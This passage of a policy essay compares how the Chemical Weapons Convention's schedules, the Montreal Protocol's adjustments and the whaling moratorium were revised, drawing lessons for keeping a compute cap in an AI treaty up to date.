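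On 4 March 2018 a Novichok poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. That June two people in nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

In April 2018, within weeks of the attack, Guatemala asked whether it might lead members to change the schedules under Article XV, and Russia recommended that the Director-General draft the changes. But only a member state can propose a change, and Kelle (2022) observes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the governments calling for action did not fully appreciate this. The procedure began on 16 October 2018, when the United States, Canada and the Netherlands made a formal proposal. More than a quarter of the time between the attack and the new listing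 had already passed.

The three governments proposed two families of Novichoks, each defined by a chemical formula with variable parts. The formulas allow carbon chains of up to ten atoms in several positions. By a rough count, one formula covers more than 6,000 compounds, even excluding branched chains.

Russia submitted its own five-part proposal on 29 November. The first two parts covered only a few members of the same families, with just six compounds in place of that 6,000-compound entry. The third was a single Novichok with a different structure. The fourth consisted of carbamates, unrelated nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The fifth was a set of 14 chemicals that some books had described as Novichoks.

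The Technical Secretariat, the Director-General's staff, evaluated both proposals against the treaty's guidelines for Schedule 1. The guidelines cover whether a chemical has been used as a weapon or closely resembles a listed one, and whether it has little or no peaceful use. The staff concluded that Russia's fifth group did not qualify. The OPCW's experts have no vote on the schedules, but this finding was influential.

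On 14 January 2019 the Council recommended the American, Canadian and Dutch proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. On 25 February the Council voted down all five parts of the Russian proposal together, largely because of the fifth. On 9 April Russia objected to the recommendation on the joint proposal and Burundi to the one on the Russian proposal, so both proposals went to the Conference, according to CBW Events, a website that reports on the treaty's meetings.

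Russia then suggested merging the two texts, but the other three sponsors insisted on separate decisions. Several states wanted the OPCW's scientific advisers to draft a compromise, but the rule that only states may propose changes prevented this too. OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records consultations among the four governments over the summer and a revised Russian proposal, dated 24 September, that omitted the fifth group.

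The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) reports that nobody asked to speak in the few seconds before the gavel fell, once, and that applause followed. The members failed to agree on a budget the same day.

### How long it took

The table follows the American, Canadian and Dutch proposal. Its dates come from the Conference's decision, OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), and the later notice of entry into force.

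| Step | Latest day if nobody objects | Actual day | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 0 | 0 | 16 October 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 | 59 | 14 December 2018 |
| Council's recommendation | 90 | 90 | 14 January 2019 |
| Objection, or end of the objection period | 180 | 175 | 9 April 2019 |
| Conference's decision | Not needed | 407 | 27 November 2019 |
| Director-General's announcement | 180 | 420 | 10 December 2019 |
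| Entry into force | 360 | 600 | 7 June 2020 |

The OPCW met every deadline, and the Council took exactly the 90 days it was allowed. Russia's objection delayed the new entries by 240 days. Without it, they would have taken effect around 11 October 2019. Almost all of the delay came from waiting for the Conference's yearly session.

In return, the list became somewhat longer, because Burundi's objection kept the Russian proposal under consideration. Its third and fourth parts, which covered carbamates, entered Schedule 1 alongside the two Novichok families. Russia may have cared mainly about getting American-researched agents onto the same list as Soviet ones. But carbamates had been missing from the schedules since 1993, and some are reportedly as poisonous as VX, one of the deadliest known nerve agents.

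The procedure accounts for only a small part of the delay. The Novichok entries took effect 826 days after the Salisbury attack, more than eleven years after Mirzayanov's book and 23 years after the treaty entered into force. For most of that time, the governments that knew about Novichoks chose not to propose adding them to the schedules.

National law can add further delay. The change became binding on all members on 7 June 2020, but the Government of Canada's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* gives 5 February 2021 as the date for Canada, one of the states that proposed the change.

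The notice period also gave states time to avoid the new duties, because they did not have to declare facilities they dismantled before the change took effect. In April 2018 Russia had announced that it would demolish a research site at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say Novichoks originated. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia would not have to declare the site if it finished the demolition by June 2020.

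The new list was out of date within about ten weeks. In August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was itself unlisted. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned of such a loophole in April of that year. The third Russian entry named one compound instead of its whole family, so a chemist could alter that compound slightly to make one the schedule did not cover. Under the general-purpose criterion, the poisoning still counted as use of a chemical weapon.

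### Advisers without a vote

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board consists of 25 scientists whom the Director-General appoints after consulting the members. They serve as individuals, not as government representatives, and keep their ordinary jobs. According to The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*, France first suggested such a body in 1987. Negotiators deliberately kept the wording vague so that each government could read it in its own way. The disagreements returned when states had to write the board's terms of reference, which a preparatory commission failed to finish in more than four years. States agreed on the terms in December 1997, and the board first met in September 1998.

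The board advised on Novichoks quickly but with little evidence. It had looked into them in 2011 and found nothing it could verify. In May 2018 the Director-General asked it for advice on new nerve agents, and it reported two months later. According to OPCW (2019), the board identified the relevant chemical families, found no established peaceful uses for them, and recommended considering whether to change the schedules. It had searched public sources, which contained almost no data on how poisonous the agents were.

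The report was still influential. OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019) notes that states cited it in their proposals and the Secretariat cited it in its evaluations. The advisers' work took two months of the 826 days.

States have not acted on some of the board's other advice. In 2018 it advised them about Schedule 3 chemicals that industry makes in large volumes, and more than a year later they had discussed no proposals in response. Commercial interests may explain why states acted on Novichoks but not on this advice. The Secretariat believed that none of the chemicals proposed for Schedule 1 had industrial uses, so listing them would cost companies almost nothing, whereas tighter rules on high-volume chemicals would affect many factories. This is only one comparison, but it is discouraging for AI, where nearly every revision would affect somebody's business.

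States have also withheld information. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023) describes "significant information gaps" about the newly listed chemicals, including how to detect them and treat exposure, and asks governments to share what they know. Some governments presumably know a lot, since at least one programme made these agents. Listing a chemical doesn't oblige states to publish their research on it.

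*The Provision and Adoption of Scientific Advice* (2024) finds that few formal decisions in the board's history have adopted its advice outright. Its examples are modest, such as guidelines on when states must declare very dilute mixtures of certain Schedule 2 chemicals. The OPCW acts more readily on advice that its own staff can carry out. For example, the Director-General set up a working group in response to the board's recommendation for work on artificial intelligence (OPCW, 2025).

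The board's longest effort concerned chemicals that act on the brain and spinal cord, which some governments wanted to keep available for police use. In 2003 it called for monitoring them, and in 2008 it warned that drug research was producing many more. In December 2021 the Conference adopted an understanding that spraying such chemicals is not a legitimate form of law enforcement. The decision clarified the general ban without adding compounds to the schedules, so it covered every present and future chemical of that kind.

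Some specialists think the OPCW should rely more on this approach, because updating the schedules is politically hard and chemists can always invent another compound. The board's 2023 report adds that AI makes it quicker and easier to design toxic chemicals that are not on any schedule. Kelle also stresses the limits of lists and wants states to reaffirm and clarify the general-purpose criterion.

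### When the number is the ban

An outdated chemical schedule weakens inspection, but a compute cap is normally not backed by a general ban, so once outdated it permits what the treaty was meant to prevent. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP, for example, a training run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP is legal however dangerous the resulting model is.

The chemical timetable would therefore be much too slow for AI. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a compute cap would become nearly 10 times too loose during an undisputed 360-day revision and 44 times too loose during a disputed 600-day one. If it falls threefold a year, the figures are 3 and 6. The parties to an AI treaty could avoid most of the extra delay by calling a special conference soon after an objection. Objections are likely, since two states objected the first time anyone tried to change the schedules.

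A treaty could also copy the general ban by forbidding any attempt to build superintelligence, however little compute it used, and treating the cap as a line for inspectors to enforce. A developer who used a secret method to attempt this just under the cap would then be breaking the law. The technical body could act against that run without first lowering the cap, much as the European Commission can designate a model below its threshold.

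However, a rule about purpose would protect an AI treaty less well than it protects the chemical one. Someone who makes a nerve agent for an assassination knows what it is for, but a developer may not know what a training run will produce. The rule would therefore catch deliberate evasion but miss accidents. In Salisbury, investigators also proved a violation by analysing samples after the attack, whereas a treaty against superintelligence has to work before anyone finishes building it. A broader rule against dangerous training, whatever the developer intended, would close more of the gap, but it would create the same legal uncertainty as the EU's open-ended rule on safeguards for image generators.

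The definitions of banned research in MIRI's drafts could follow the schedules more directly by covering families of methods. Such entries would stay useful for longer than entries naming a single algorithm, which a programmer could alter slightly to avoid the ban. But broad entries are easy to accept only when the whole family has no lawful use, as with Novichoks, and most ways of making AI training more efficient are also useful for harmless models.

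The secrecy around Novichoks could also recur with AI. If the technical body cut a cap from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, every government would know that somebody had found a far more efficient way to train models. A state that discovered the method might keep quiet for the same reasons that Western governments did in the 1990s, and the body would learn of it late or not at all.

Article XV still has a procedure that AI negotiators should want. A change is approved unless a state objects, an objection leads to a vote, and the result binds every state in the treaty. States accepted this for a list of chemicals that almost nobody sells, where a general ban already applied. The United States and China would give up much more if two thirds of the world's governments could lower a limit on their largest AI companies.

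## The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit gases that destroy the ozone layer. It is the strongest existing example of states tightening a treaty's numerical limits without ratifying it again. Members can lower a limit at one of their meetings, and the lower limit binds all of them, including any that voted against it. They changed limits this way at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018.

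The most important changes concerned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1987 developed countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. By the end of 1992 they had agreed to stop using them by 1996. Unlike the chemical weapons schedules, these limits are not backed by a general ban, so what is legal depends only on the number. A cap on training compute would work the same way.

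### How an adjustment works

The treaty limits each group of chemicals to a percentage of what a country used in a base year, which for the main CFCs is 1986. Countries weight each tonne by how much ozone the chemical destroys. A tonne of CFC-113, a cleaning solvent, counts as 0.8 tonnes, and a tonne of halon-1301, a gas for putting out fires, counts as 10.

Members can adjust the limits, the dates and the weights. Article 2, paragraph 9 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out the steps:

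1. The secretariat sends a proposal to all members at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The members make every effort to agree by consensus.
3. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by two thirds of those present and voting. The votes in favour must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones.
4. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, notifies every member.
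5. Six months after that notice the adjustment binds them all, unless they chose another date.

If all 198 members voted, an adjustment would need 132 votes. The nearly 150 developing countries could supply all of them, but the adjustment would still fail without a majority of the developed countries. Neither group can pass an adjustment without the other, and no single country, including the United States or China, has a veto. A government that loses the vote can escape the new limit only by leaving the treaty.

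The voting rule used to favour the largest users. The original text, reprinted in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled gases. In 1990 the members replaced this test with the two majorities. They had to ratify that change because the quick procedure covers numbers and dates but not the voting rule.

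The members have adopted every adjustment by consensus, never by vote, so no state has yet had to obey a limit it voted against. The possibility of a vote may still have helped them agree, since a government that expects to lose does better by bargaining for a later date than by refusing. But no great power has yet lost a vote on something it cares about, which is the case that matters most for AI.

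The procedure also takes longer than six months. The members agreed their first adjustments on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991). The first set took 251 days, the second 301 and the third 242, because the UN needed two to four months to send out the notice that starts the six-month period. The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this delay by starting the period on the day of the decision.

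### Adjustments and amendments

Members can adjust limits only for chemicals already on the treaty's lists. They must amend the treaty to add a chemical, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change? | Any member | Any member |
| Who decides on it? | The meeting, by consensus or a two-thirds vote with both majorities | The meeting, by consensus or a two-thirds vote, and then each state for itself |
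| How long does it take? | Six months' notice, then eight to ten months after the decision | More than two years for the most recent one, and longer for states that ratify late |
| What if they fail to agree? | The existing schedule continues | The chemical stays outside the treaty |
| Can a state opt out? | Only by leaving the treaty | Yes, by not ratifying |

The 1990 meeting in London adopted both an adjustment, which cut CFCs and halons, and an amendment, which added other chemicals, including the solvent carbon tetrachloride. The adjustment bound every member by March 1991, but the European Community was still approving the amendment nine months later. In its *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991), the Council of the European Communities noted that "only the amendment needs to be approved". DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, counted 170 states in the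 treaty in September 1999, of which only 136 had ratified the London amendment and 99 the next one.

The most recent amendment shows the same delay. In October 2016, members meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which companies had adopted as replacements for CFCs. HFCs do little harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019 for the states that had ratified it. The US Senate approved it only in September 2022, although Congress had passed a law in 2020 to cut HFCs.

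Once states have ratified controls on a chemical, the members can adjust its limits without another ratification. An AI treaty on this model could lower its training cap quickly, but its members would have to ratify any extension to a new kind of activity, such as running a model. This seems fair, since a government that has accepted a limit on training hasn't agreed to a limit on use. However, the treaty would be slow to respond if the danger moved from training to use.

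### From a 50% cut to a ban

The 1987 text froze developed countries' use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut the limit to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. The last cut would take effect unless two thirds of the members, representing two thirds of total consumption, voted to stop it, so a deadlock would have led to the stricter limit. This is a precedent for a compute cap that falls on a schedule unless the parties vote otherwise.

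Scientists soon found that the damage was worse than negotiators had assumed. The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records the argument in London that the 1987 targets were not ambitious enough. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990) gives the new schedule, which ended in a complete ban from 2000. The members also promised to meet in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". At that meeting, in Copenhagen, they brought the ban forward to 1996, except for uses they agreed were essential (UNEP, *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting*, 1992).

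The table gives the most that a developed country could use in each year, as a percentage of its 1986 level.

| Year | 1987 text | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The 1987 text would have let a country use nearly five times its 1986 amount in total from 1994 to 2000. The London schedule allowed about two and a half times the 1986 amount, and the Copenhagen schedule allowed half the 1986 amount. Together, the two adjustments removed about nine tenths of what the original treaty permitted for those years.

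The London adjustment also loosened one limit by dropping the cut to 80% that was due in July 1993. The limit for 1994 rose from 80% to 100%, until the Copenhagen adjustment lowered it to 25%. The procedure can loosen limits as easily as tighten them, and the members have mostly tightened them because they wanted to. An AI treaty with the same procedure could just as easily raise its cap.

Some of these changes gave industry little warning. In 1990 the members had set a ban on halons, the fire-fighting gases, for 2000. In November 1992 they moved it to 1 January 1994, so companies that had planned for ten years' notice had thirteen months left. Developing countries that used little CFC could delay each step by ten years, and a fund that the members created in London paid for new equipment.

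### The assessment panels

Any adjustment must be based on an expert assessment. Since 1990 the treaty has required members to review its limits at least every four years and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each review. The members created four panels at their first meeting and later merged two of them. The three current panels cover atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss on health and nature, and technology and economics.

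The panels advise but have no vote, so they are much weaker than the technical body in MIRI's drafts. Their influence comes from reporting at fixed intervals, which means governments regularly have to discuss whether the numbers are still right. A state that opposes a cut can't keep the subject off the agenda by refusing to study it.

The technology panel includes people from companies that make or use the chemicals. According to DeSombre, the political scientist Owen Greene found that this helped the treaty work. Staff whom oil and gas companies sent to the panels on halons later changed how their own companies, and eventually the whole industry, fought fires. Companies also had knowledge that governments needed, such as whether a new coolant would corrode an old compressor.

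American officials relied on an industry letter when they raised the limit on computer exports in 2002. The Montreal Protocol's panel is probably harder to mislead because its members come from rival companies, some of which sell the replacements and want the old product gone. An AI panel would have few members like that, because nearly every company with expert knowledge of frontier training would want a higher cap.

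### Did the limits produce the substitutes?

DeSombre shows that CFC makers accepted the treaty before they had replacements, contrary to a common assumption. DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped looking for replacements at the beginning of the 1980s and started again only in 1986, during the negotiations. That year the industry's lobby group concluded that satisfactory alternatives "will not become available in the foreseeable future". In 1988 DuPont and the telephone company AT&T announced replacements at competitive prices for electronics, food packaging and other uses.

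Most rich countries stopped using ozone-depleting chemicals earlier than the treaty required. DeSombre thinks such a change in industry would have been inconceivable without international rules, although the early phase-out could suggest that the limits were easy to meet. Many replacements cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so companies would develop them only if they knew that customers would have to buy them.

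The evidence on the adjustments themselves is less clear. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, two years before the London meeting, so the members may partly have been recording a decision industry had already made. A US tax on CFCs also played a part. It began in 1990 at $1.37 a pound and reached $5.35 by 1995. Some analysts give the tax more credit than the limits, but DeSombre replies that Congress would hardly have passed it without the treaty. The adjustments probably mattered most for the remaining half of CFC use, which the 1987 text would have left legal indefinitely.

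### The methyl bromide exemptions

The same procedure worked much less well with methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries. Farmers had no comparable replacement. In 1997 the members adjusted the treaty to ban the gas in developed countries from 2005, but they allowed exemptions for uses they agreed were critical.

*Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., describes how the American exemption arose. In May 2002 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited users to apply. Its biologists and economists reviewed the applications, and in February 2003 the government requested about 10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for sixteen uses. The technology panel and its methyl bromide committee, both expert bodies, assessed the request and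 made a recommendation. The Protocol's member countries deadlocked over the exemptions that November and called a special meeting.

In March 2004 they granted the United States 8,942 tonnes. Companies could newly produce or import 7,659 tonnes of this and had to take the rest from stocks. The new production and imports came to 30% of what the country had used in 1991, almost exactly the limit for 2003 and 2004, so in its first year the American ban did not reduce the amount companies could newly supply. The exemption shrank in later years and ended only after 2016.

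The best evidence that industry captured part of the process points mainly to the national stage. The EPA approved the maximum methyl bromide exemption that the treaty's members had allowed. It refused to publish the size of the national stockpile, citing a pending lawsuit, although the court record suggested that the stockpile was at least as large as the whole exemption. It also let farmers without an exemption buy from the stockpile. When an environmental group sued, an industry panel joined the case on the EPA's side. The panel members' law firm, Wiley Rein & Fielding, said they produced and imported all the methyl bromide in the United States.

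The expert panels are harder to judge. They relied on data from the governments seeking exemptions, much as a technical body for AI would rely on data from developers. Yet in the CFC programme their members refused a number of applications for essential uses. Methyl bromide applications seem to have been more difficult to refuse, because experts could reject a CFC application by pointing to a replacement, but many uses of methyl bromide had no comparable one.

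### Consent given in advance

International law normally binds a state only to rules it has accepted. An adjustment can bind a state that voted against it, so lawyers have asked in what sense that state consented. *The Legitimacy of International Governance* (Bodansky 1999) distinguishes consent to a particular rule from general consent to a way of making rules. Every member gave general consent when it ratified the Protocol, and international law allows states to accept majority decisions.

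Bodansky doubts that this is enough to make the results legitimate. Quick procedures usually leave the decision to a country's executive, so a new obligation can take effect without a vote in its legislature. The US Senate approved a treaty in 1988 that would halve CFC use, and the adjustments turned it into a ban without another Senate vote on CFCs. Congress wrote its own CFC ban into the Clean Air Act in 1990, but the treaty would have bound the country anyway. Most treaties with quick procedures, including the chemical weapons treaty and the convention on trade in endangered species, give a state some way to object, but the Protocol's adjustments do not.

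In *Autonomous institutional arrangements in multilateral environmental agreements*, Churchill and Ulfstein (2000) describe the regular meetings that environmental treaties create as a new kind of body, less than a full international organisation but with its own powers to develop the treaty's rules. On this view, a state that joins the treaty consents to both the body and its powers. Jutta Brunnée's *COPing with Consent* (2002) argues that formal consent explains only part of why states follow such rules, and that taking part in making them also matters.

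Wiersema (2009), in *The New International Law-Makers*, describes decisions that members adopt by consensus and that take effect for all of them without ratification or a right to opt out. Scott, in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law*, thinks such innovations have stretched the principle of consent without really departing from it.

The survey *Treaty Amendment Procedures* helps explain why few treaties copy the Protocol. Environmental treaties have become easier to amend, but they usually give states some way to avoid being bound, so members end up with different obligations. Drafters of an AI treaty would have to choose between that result and the Protocol's uniform obligations. Members would gain little from a treaty that left them with different compute caps, which favours the Protocol's approach. But the objection that this approach can bind states against their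 will has stayed theoretical only because no government has ever lost a vote.

### Decisions that American courts won't enforce

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the environmental group in the methyl bromide case, argued that the EPA had violated the members' decisions. In 1997 the members had agreed that a country should allow new production only if existing stocks could not meet the need, and only after taking all feasible steps to use less. The 2004 decision repeated those conditions.

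In August 2006 the court held that American courts could not enforce these decisions as law. The treaty set no conditions for critical uses and provided only that members would agree on them, which the court called an "agreement to agree". The judges compared this to a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel. They reasoned that if representatives of the three countries later agreed on a limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would think that American speed limits had changed. They added that treating the decisions as law would raise serious constitutional questions, including under the nondelegation doctrine. This remark attracted most of the early comment, according to Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006).

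A formal adjustment has a different legal status from an ordinary decision. When Congress wrote the Protocol into the Clean Air Act in 1990, it defined the treaty to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". It also told the EPA to speed up its own schedule if the Parties sped up theirs. The methyl bromide ban that began in 2005 came from an adjustment and had the force of American law, but the conditions on its exemptions came from ordinary decisions and did not.

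Congress can also withdraw this treatment. For methyl bromide, it barred the EPA from being stricter than the treaty's schedule as of 21 October 1998, so a later adjustment could not have brought the American ban forward. The judges did not decide whether Congress may adopt a treaty body's future changes in advance. Their constitutional concern could extend to adjustments, but it would be weaker there because an American agency writes the domestic rule after each one.

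In an AI treaty, the conditions on an exemption would need the same backing in American law as a change to the cap. If a technical body let a company exceed the cap for safety research provided it kept the model's weights secure, American courts could not enforce that condition unless Congress or an agency had made it law.

### Which conditions hold for AI training

DeSombre warns that ozone was an unusually easy problem because it involved a limited set of man-made chemicals and companies could profit from replacing them. AI training shares some of these advantages.

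A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest AI training runs also come from a few companies, and even fewer make the chips. But a compute cap has to fall as algorithms improve, and each cut increases the number of people able to break it, whereas lowering the CFC limit from 50% to zero did not enable anyone new to make CFCs. At a limit of 10^22 FLOP, anyone with 16 H100 chips could exceed the cap in little more than a week.

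The biggest difference between the Montreal Protocol and an AI treaty is the effect of substitutes. The Protocol made it profitable for chemical companies to find a safer product that kept food equally cold. AI developers under a compute cap would also look for substitutes, but the best substitute for compute is a more efficient algorithm, which makes the cap obsolete. The stricter the cap, the more such an algorithm would be worth. The incentive that made the Protocol succeed would therefore undermine an AI treaty, unless its members could also stop the research. Some customers might be able to use narrow systems or existing models instead of a more powerful general one, but a company trying to build the most capable system in the world would have no substitute. In that respect, AI is closer to methyl bromide than to CFCs.

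Governments can measure chemicals well by adding up production and imports, subtracting exports, and checking the total against air samples. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that somebody was making CFC-11 again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Smuggling still flourished in the 1990s, when industry estimated that up to 20% of the CFCs in use came from the black market. Inspectors struggled to recognise illegal CFCs because recycled ones were still legal and developing countries could make new ones. Regulators can also measure a training run in FLOP, but air samples would not reveal a hidden one. Exemptions and different limits for different countries would make illegal runs harder to recognise, as they did with CFCs.

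A tonne of CFC-11 destroys as much ozone today as it did in 1987, so a limit stayed equally strict even if nobody adjusted it. The members could therefore wait two or three years between adjustments, and the fourteen to sixteen months from proposal to binding limit did little harm. A compute cap, by contrast, would become 15 to 21 times too loose over those months if algorithmic progress were tenfold a year, and about four times too loose if it were threefold. The Protocol's procedure would be fast enough for AI only if the cap were already falling on a schedule.

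The treaty also discouraged members from leaving. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of its entry into force, so a country that left to escape an adjustment could no longer have sold CFCs to them. States that supply advanced chips could similarly threaten to cut off most countries that left an AI treaty. They could not easily threaten the United States, whose companies design most of those chips, and the threat against China weakens as it learns to make its own. A rule without an opt-out would therefore hold for those two countries only while each preferred staying in the treaty to leaving it.

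## The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission has kept the commercial catch limit for every stock of whales at zero since the 1985/86 season, although it has a committee of scientists to advise on the limit and a fairly quick way to change it. Members adopted zero as a temporary measure while the scientists worked out safer limits. The scientists developed a method for calculating them, which the Commission accepted but has never used.

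### The Schedule and the right to object

Governments signed the whaling convention in Washington in December 1946. An annex called the Schedule lists the protected species, the hunting seasons, the closed waters and the largest catch allowed in a season. Each member has one vote. Changing the Schedule takes three quarters of the votes cast, so abstentions don't count, while other decisions need a simple majority. Under the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), reprinted by the Centre for International Law, changes to the Schedule must be "based on scientific findings" and must take account of the interests of whalers and of people who buy whale products. They may not limit the number of factory ships or divide the catch among them. The convention's purpose, as stated in its preamble, is to conserve whales and so make possible "the orderly development of the whaling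 industry".

A change takes effect 90 days after the Commission notifies the members, unless one of them objects. An objection gives the others a further 90 days to object too, and a late objection can add up to 30 more. After 210 days at most, the change binds every member except those that objected, and it binds them only if they withdraw their objections. Members of the Montreal Protocol cannot opt out of an adjustment in this way. Gambell, who was the Commission's secretary when he wrote *International Management of Whales and Whaling* (1993), doubts that governments would have approved the convention without this right to object.

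### Catch limits set too high

The first overall catch limit for Antarctic whaling was 16,000 "blue whale units" for the 1946/47 season. One unit equaled one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, based on the oil each species yielded. The limit was about two thirds of the average prewar catch. Governments could accept it because the war had sunk many of the factory ships, leaving fewer fleets to share the total.

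The unit was based on how much oil a whale yielded, regardless of how rare its species was, so crews could count even the rarest species toward the total. Because the Commission couldn't divide the total between fleets, each one raced to take as much as possible before the season closed. Gambell writes that the Commission kept the total "far too high" at the insistence of the whaling countries, whose companies wanted the catch, even though the stocks were obviously declining.

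Norway and the Netherlands left the Commission in 1959 in a dispute over national shares, and for two seasons it set no catch limit. They returned after the five Antarctic whaling nations settled the shares among themselves in 1962.

Meanwhile the Commission had asked three experts on animal populations, all from countries without Antarctic fleets, to work out how many whales the stocks could lose. It said it would bring the catch limit into line with their findings by 1964. But the whaling countries would not accept so large a cut, and the other members would not vote for a limit much above the scientific advice. At a special meeting in May 1965, members finally agreed to bring the catch below the sustainable level over three years. This took longer than planned because the scientists then found that the sustainable level was lower than they had thought. The Commission kept the blue whale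 unit until 1972.

### The vote for zero

In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. *Evolution of the IWC Scientific Committee* (Goodman, 2017) reports that the Commission's Scientific Committee concluded that science did not justify a halt covering every stock. Goodman is not a neutral observer, since he has sat on Japan's delegation since 1998, but he cites the committee's own report.

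The Commission instead adopted a procedure in 1974 that judged each stock separately. It compared a stock's size with the size at which it would produce the largest surplus of young whales, and it banned hunting if the stock was more than 10% below that level. The procedure needed figures that nobody could estimate well, such as the number of whales before hunting began. New estimates came every year, and a small revision could move a stock across a threshold and drastically change its catch limit. By the early 1980s the scientists could hardly agree on advice for any stock that was not already protected.

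Goodman counts 29 moratorium proposals between 1972 and 1982, of which one succeeded. It passed on 23 July 1982 by 25 votes to 7 with five abstentions, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*. It needed 24 of the 32 votes cast. All seven votes against came from countries with whaling industries.

The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* added paragraph 10(e), which set commercial catch limits at zero for the 1985/86 season "and thereafter". Members promised to review the paragraph in light of the best scientific advice and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess its effects and consider other limits. The Commission missed that deadline, but the ban stayed in place because the paragraph had no expiry date.

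### Three ways around the ban

Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time, so the ban did not bind them. Norway never withdrew its objection and sets its own catch limits. According to Statista, Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to shut Japanese boats out of American fishing grounds.

Japan then relied on Article VIII of the convention, which lets any government license its own citizens to kill whales for research, in whatever numbers it thinks fit. Between 1987 and 2019 Japan took 17,637 whales this way. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled against its Antarctic programme because the scientific aims did not justify so many deaths. Japan started a new Antarctic programme the following year.

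Iceland voted against the moratorium but did not object before the deadline. It left the Commission in 1992 and later asked to rejoin with a reservation, a statement that it would not accept paragraph 10(e). At the 2001 meeting, 16 members refused to vote on the reservation because they thought the vote illegal, according to the International Whaling Commission's *2001 Annual Meeting* (2001). Members let Iceland attend only as an observer. They turned it away again the next year by 25 votes to 20, but it rejoined later in 2002 with its reservation and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Leaving and rejoining in effect allowed Iceland to object twenty years late. A treaty that sets a deadline for opting out also needs to set the terms on which former members may rejoin.

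The ban has probably still saved many whales. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), which campaigns against whaling, counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986, or roughly 1,150 a year. In the 1960s whalers killed nearly 70,000 a year. Catches had already fallen before 1986 because fewer whales were left, so the moratorium doesn't explain the whole difference. A few objecting countries also do less harm here than they would under an AI treaty, because Norway's catch doesn't undo the benefit of other countries sparing whales.

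### A formula for safe catches

After the 1982 vote, the Scientific Committee spent over eight years on a new method for setting catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure. Scientists working alone or in pairs wrote five competing versions and tested them by computer simulation. Each simulation created an artificial whale population of known size, gave the procedure imperfect data about it, and tested whether the catches the procedure allowed would deplete the population over the long term. The committee chose Justin Cooke's version in 1991.

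The formula needs estimates of current whale numbers from sighting surveys and a record of past catches. It fits a very simple population model to these data to estimate how far hunting has reduced the stock and what share of it whalers could take each year indefinitely. The catch limit is zero if the stock is below half its original size. Above that level, the limit rises steadily, reaching one and a half times the sustainable share for a stock that has never been hunted.

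For example, a stock at 75% of its original size is halfway between those two points, so the formula allows three quarters of the sustainable share. If that share were 2% a year and there were 10,000 whales, the limit would be 150. But none of these figures is exact, so the procedure calculates a range of possible limits, each with a probability, and uses the middle one. The Commission later raised the cut-off from 50% to 54% and asked for stocks to be at around 72% of their original size after a century.

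The rule for missing data is especially relevant to an AI limit. If ten years pass without a new survey, the catch limit falls every year by a fifth of the recent average catch until somebody supplies new data or it reaches zero. A government that wants to keep whaling therefore has a reason to pay for surveys. A compute cap could similarly fall by a set amount each year unless developers supplied test results. This would give companies a reason to provide evidence that the technical body needs and that they otherwise have little to gain from providing, though they would still choose which evidence to supply.

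### Accepted in 1994, never applied

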